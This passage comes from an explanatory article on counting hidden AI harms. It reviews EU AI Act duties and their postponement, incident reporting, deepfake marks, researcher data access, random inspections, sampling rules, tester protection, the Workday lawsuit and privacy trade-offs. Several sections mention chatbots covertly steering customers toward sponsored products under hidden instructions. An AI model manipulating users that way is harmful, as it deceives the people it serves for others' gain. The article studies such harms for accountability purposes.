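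A register of declared AI tools would be a worse starting point, because a random sample from it can't include a tool that an agency left out. New York City, for example, relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

Counting violations of this law also does not measure how many applicants were harmed. The required audits measure only differences in outcomes by race and gender, as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, so an employer could publish an audit showing no disparities while its software marked down older applicants. An employer that treats everyone fairly could still violate the law by forgetting to publish its audit. Counting lost interviews would require the applicants' scores and outcomes, or a tester audit of the employer.

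### When the records are missing

The Dutch reconstruction was possible because DUO still had scores and decisions from ten years earlier. Many other records had been lost or had never existed. DUO had adjusted the formula's weights in 2010 using data on 934 students but had not documented its reasoning. Statistics Netherlands doesn't track where students' grandparents were born, so nobody could test whether the checks were biased against the grandchildren of migrants.

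Hospital reviewers face the same limit. If a nurse gives the wrong drug and nobody writes it down, the record may look normal, which is one reason Classen and colleagues call their count a minimum. With hidden profiling, whoever would have to keep the record may also have the most to lose from an inspection.

It also matters whose files survive. If DUO had kept records only of the 1,240 students it caught, Statistics Netherlands could still have calculated that 86.3% had a non-European background. But without records of the other 247,410 recipients, nobody could have compared the groups' chances of a visit or worked out how much the formula and the staff each contributed to the gap. Similarly, if an employer deletes the scores of rejected applicants, an inspector has files only on the people the software favoured.

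## What could governments require?

A law can require companies and agencies to keep records like DUO's old scores, report harms, tell people when AI is involved, or let outsiders inspect their systems. Which duty would help depends on which number is missing. An incident report adds to the count of known harms and a usage figure gives the exposure, while a notice mainly helps people recognise what happened to them.

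The European Union has gone furthest, at least in its written law. Its AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but days earlier an amending law had postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education and credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, states that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

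### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text.

| Duty | Status | What it could help to count |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models (AI Act, Article 55) | In force since August 2025 | Known harms |
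| Report serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | In force since August 2026, but with little to apply to yet | Known harms |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI, and label deepfakes (Article 50) | In force since August 2026 | Harms that victims can link to AI |
| Put machine-readable marks on synthetic content (Article 50) | In force since August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones | Synthetic files |
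| Tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them (Article 26) | Postponed to December 2027 | People exposed |
| Explain such a decision on request (Article 86) | In force since August 2026, but with little to apply to yet | Causes of single decisions |
| Share data with researchers (Digital Services Act, Article 40) | In force | Public posts and their audience |
| Report critical incidents at leading AI developers (California's SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | Known catastrophes and security failures |
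| The same in New York (RAISE Act) | From 2027 | Known catastrophes and security failures |

The EU did not postpone Articles 73 and 86, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the two articles will probably have almost no practical effect. The European Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

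If a hiring tool is already on the market by December 2027, its maker can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements as long as the design doesn't change significantly, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It also gives August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Early counts will therefore mostly cover new or redesigned products.

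### Incident reports depend on awareness

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established that the system probably caused it. The report is due within 15 days of the company becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*), so the deadline never starts if nobody becomes aware of the harm.

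In the invented example at the beginning, people linked only 200 of 10,000 harms to AI. A perfectly enforced reporting duty would raise the number of records from 30 to 200, leaving 9,800 harms unrecorded.

The definitions exclude further harms. A "serious incident" means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Hiring software that discriminates could fall under the last of these. A chatbot that steers customers towards sponsored books would not normally count as high-risk, and no single purchase would be a serious incident. Article 55 applies to companies that develop the most powerful models but not to businesses that use them, so it does not require a shop to report that it instructs such a model to push certain products.

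The American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are narrower still. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as covering only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over AI at a handful of leading developers. Neither would cover the book chatbot, Molly Kelley's photographs or the scores that Eightfold allegedly gave to applicants. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that SB 53 also created a hotline for the public, but people can't use it to report harms they don't know about.

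A Chinese regulation that Wei and Heim mention requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government. A company can find such content by scanning its own outputs, so the count doesn't depend on victims coming forward. Content that the Chinese government forbids is not the same as content that harms somebody, but a democracy could apply the same reporting requirement to sexual deepfakes.

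Mengesha and colleagues also object that no European body has to combine the reports or publish them. The claim about combining them seems too strong for Article 73, because national authorities must pass every serious incident on to the Commission, which could add them up. But the aims listed in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) are early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust, and do not include measuring how common the harms are.

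### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. In the book experiment, that disclosure wouldn't have revealed that the chatbot was promoting certain books.

The duty to label deepfakes has a similar weakness. It applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A European who did what the man in Minnesota did would not have to label the images.

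Machine-readable marks are more useful for counting, because a platform's software can detect them whether or not the person in the picture knows it exists. The count would be a minimum, since fraudsters can strip the marks or use tools that don't add them. It would also be a poor guide to the trend at first. Files made before 2 August 2026 don't need marks, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, and many older systems only had to start adding them on 2 December. The number of marked files should therefore rise steeply around the turn of the year even if people don't make more synthetic content.

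Since 2 December the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual fakes of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to make these fakes, and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. One safeguard the European Union suggests is software that detects abuse, which would give companies a record of attempts. But the ban excludes realistic pictures in which intimate parts are not visible. The estimate of three million images from Grok included pictures of people in swimwear and underwear, so a count using the legal definition would be much lower.

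For profiling, the most important duty is the postponed one in Article 26. Employers, banks and others who use a high-risk system will have to tell people that it helped make a decision about them. An applicant who knows this can mention it in a survey or a complaint, so regulators should expect the number of records to jump after December 2027 even if the number of harms doesn't change.

The number of notices would also be a good measure of exposure, which incident databases lack. Article 26 doesn't require employers to report that number, but requiring it would add very little burden.

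The right to an explanation in Article 86 adds less. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. To use it, the person has to know about the decision, suspect that it did harm, and ask for an explanation. The explanation covers only that decision and gives them no others to compare it with.

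### AlgorithmWatch's request to X

The Digital Services Act is a separate European law that requires very large platforms and search engines to give data to researchers who study risks to society. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, wanted to use the law to find accounts and apps that promote "nudification" tools. The data would have helped show how many such advertisements there were and perhaps how many people saw them, but not how many women the tools' customers then targeted.

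In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under Article 40(12), which covers publicly accessible posts. X refused, saying the application had not shown a connection to the risks named in the law. According to Marsh, who leads AlgorithmWatch's technical research, X had rejected many other researchers in exactly the same words. AlgorithmWatch complained through X's online form in July and later wrote to members of its staff, but nobody answered.

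Apple and Google gave fairly easy access to data from their app stores, where early tests found few obvious nudification apps. Meta provided data only under burdensome rules, some of which made it harder to report the violations researchers found. An estimate based only on the cooperative platforms could therefore be too low.

At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Marsh calls this a positive but hesitant step after long-running violations. A fine that comes months or years later can't recover posts that users have since deleted. A fixed deadline for answering researchers' applications would help, as would letting a regulator decide on them instead of the platform. Another part of Article 40 already gives national regulators this role for data that isn't public.

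The law is also limited in addressing covert manipulation because it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot belongs to a very large platform or search engine, or counts as one itself. It does not cover private conversations with other chatbots.

### Inspections and logs

The EU has recently strengthened the powers that random inspections would need. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep its data. It can also act without a complaint.

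The law does not provide for choosing companies at random. Where an inspection needs a judge's permission, the judge has to check that it isn't arbitrary and may ask why the AI Office suspects a violation. If the company was chosen at random, the office may have no grounds for suspicion to offer. Lawmakers who want a usable estimate of hidden harms would probably have to authorise random inspections explicitly, or have the regulator request a random set of files instead of visiting.

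The AI Office also supervises only some systems, mainly those that run on the provider's own general-purpose model and those that are part of very large platforms. National authorities will supervise most hiring software. By summer 2026, only a limited number of countries had told the Commission whom to contact, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Inspectors also need records. Once Article 26 applies, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That may be long enough to check recent decisions, but it is far too short for a study like the one of DUO, which relied on ten-year-old records.

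### Published figures, and companies that stop looking

Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a more direct solution. They want AI companies to publish regular reports, as social media platforms do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, how often users encountered it, and how well its countermeasures work. The reports would directly give the number of harmful outputs, but calculating a rate would require the company to publish the total number of outputs too. Outsiders would also need the sample size and the detector's sensitivity and specificity, which OpenAI left out of its figures on users in distress.

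Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their proposal can't cover people who run open models on their own devices. They expect most users to prefer online services, but someone who makes sexual images of acquaintances has a good reason to run a model locally instead.

A more serious objection is that companies may search less thoroughly for harm if they have to report what they find. Wei and Heim similarly argue that fear of fines can deter the people who know most from reporting incidents. They recommend considering separate systems for learning from incidents and for punishment. In American aviation, staff can report safety problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can keep the staff's names secret.

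Aviation reporting can work very well. In a longer 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the American aviation authority's database. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Covert harms are unlikely to be reported as fully, because pilots usually know when they have hit a bird. Confidential reporting could still help when employees know what a sales chatbot's instructions contain.

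For the companies themselves, a better remedy is to require them to check a fixed number of conversations, whatever they find. The regulator could also make them publish the highest rate of harm consistent with their results. By the 3/n rule, a company that checks 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no harm can only rule out rates above 1%. If it has 100 million conversations a month, it would have to publish "up to 1 million" harmful conversations. Checking 30,000 and finding none would lower this to 10,000, so checking more conversations would improve the company's published figure.

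This remedy is expensive for small firms. The precision of a sample depends almost entirely on how many conversations it contains, not on how many the company has. To measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a company needs to check

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 9,500

conversations, whether it has a million users or a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that software can do most of the sorting and that large companies already employ moderators, but a start-up may have neither the moderators nor the money for medical or legal experts.

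A regulator could instead pool conversations from small firms. Fifty companies that each submitted 190 would provide the 9,500 needed for one estimate for the whole group, if the regulator allowed for differences in use. The AI Act already simplifies some paperwork for small firms, and the amending law extended much of this to companies with up to about 750 employees. But exempting small firms altogether would be risky. Marsh points out that nudification tools have become fairly simple to build, so a handful of people could run one with a very large number of victims. The number of users or outputs would be a better threshold than the number of employees.

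### Protecting testers

Tester audits measure how differently companies treat comparable people, but the testers bear the legal risk. A government could prohibit companies from suing or banning testers who follow a published protocol, such as one that limits how many applications they send to each employer. Companies will reasonably object that fraudsters could then claim to be testers. Registration could prevent this, but testers should register with a regulator rather than with companies, because a company that knew which accounts were tests could treat them better.

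The new European ban contains a narrow protection of this kind. Anyone who tests whether an image generator makes child sexual abuse material normally risks committing a serious crime. The amending law allows an exception for legitimate testing, but only where national law provides a defence, so the same test may be legal in one country and a crime in another. Testing for sexual fakes of adults is easier because volunteers can consent to the use of their own photographs.

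### Finding the victims afterwards

A court can sometimes reach people who never complained. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications, in a federal court in California. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. These people can receive a notice and decide whether to join.

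Few of these applicants could have identified themselves. To find them, someone has to combine Workday's records of which employers used which features with the records of who applied and what the software recommended. Estimating hidden harm requires this information, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can get it.

The case also shows how much the possible counts differ. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. That figure measures exposure and includes applications from people of all ages. At an average of 20 rejected applications per person, it would represent 55 million people. Far fewer will eventually join the case, and their number will mostly reflect how many people read the notice and thought joining was worth the trouble. A random sample of the traced applications, with an expert judgement on each,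 would give a far better estimate of harm than either the number of rejections or the number of people who join.

Notifying victims of intimate harms can itself hurt them. A woman who learns from the police that a colleague made sexual images of her may be distressed by files that nobody else would ever have seen. But if she isn't told, she can't demand their removal, seek compensation or avoid the man. The case for telling her is strongest if copies may still be circulating or she still has contact with the offender, and weakest if the police have destroyed the only copy. Researchers don't need to settle this question to count victims, because they can estimate how many women appear in seized files without contacting them.

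### The conflict with privacy

Counting covert manipulation requires people or software to examine private conversations, which people may fear more than the manipulation. Sampling partly answers this objection. If a company with 100 million conversations a month examined 9,500 of them, each conversation would have about a one in 10,000 chance of being picked. The company could remove names first, and the regulator would need only the totals.

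Long-term storage is harder to justify. A company can estimate the rate of harm by sampling its records right away, checking the sample and deleting the rest. But to trace victims years later, it has to keep identifiable records on everyone, including people it never harmed. Those records can be stolen, or a government can demand them.

Which records companies should have to keep, and for how long, depends on how much this would intrude on people's privacy. An employer already has an applicant's CV, so keeping the score and decision with it for several years adds little intrusion and makes cases like Mobley's possible. Confessions to an AI companion are much more sensitive, so keeping only a small sample and deleting it quickly seems better, even though most victims of manipulation could then never learn that they were manipulated.

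Measuring discrimination raises the same conflict, because an auditor can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. The amended AI Act lets companies use such sensitive data to detect bias, but only if other data won't do, and they must delete it afterwards and may not pass it on. These restrictions protect people, but they also prevent outside researchers from checking a company's result on the same data. Under the Act, companies whose systems are not high-risk have no obligation to look for bias. Linking the records through a statistics office, as in the Dutch case, avoids some of these problems.
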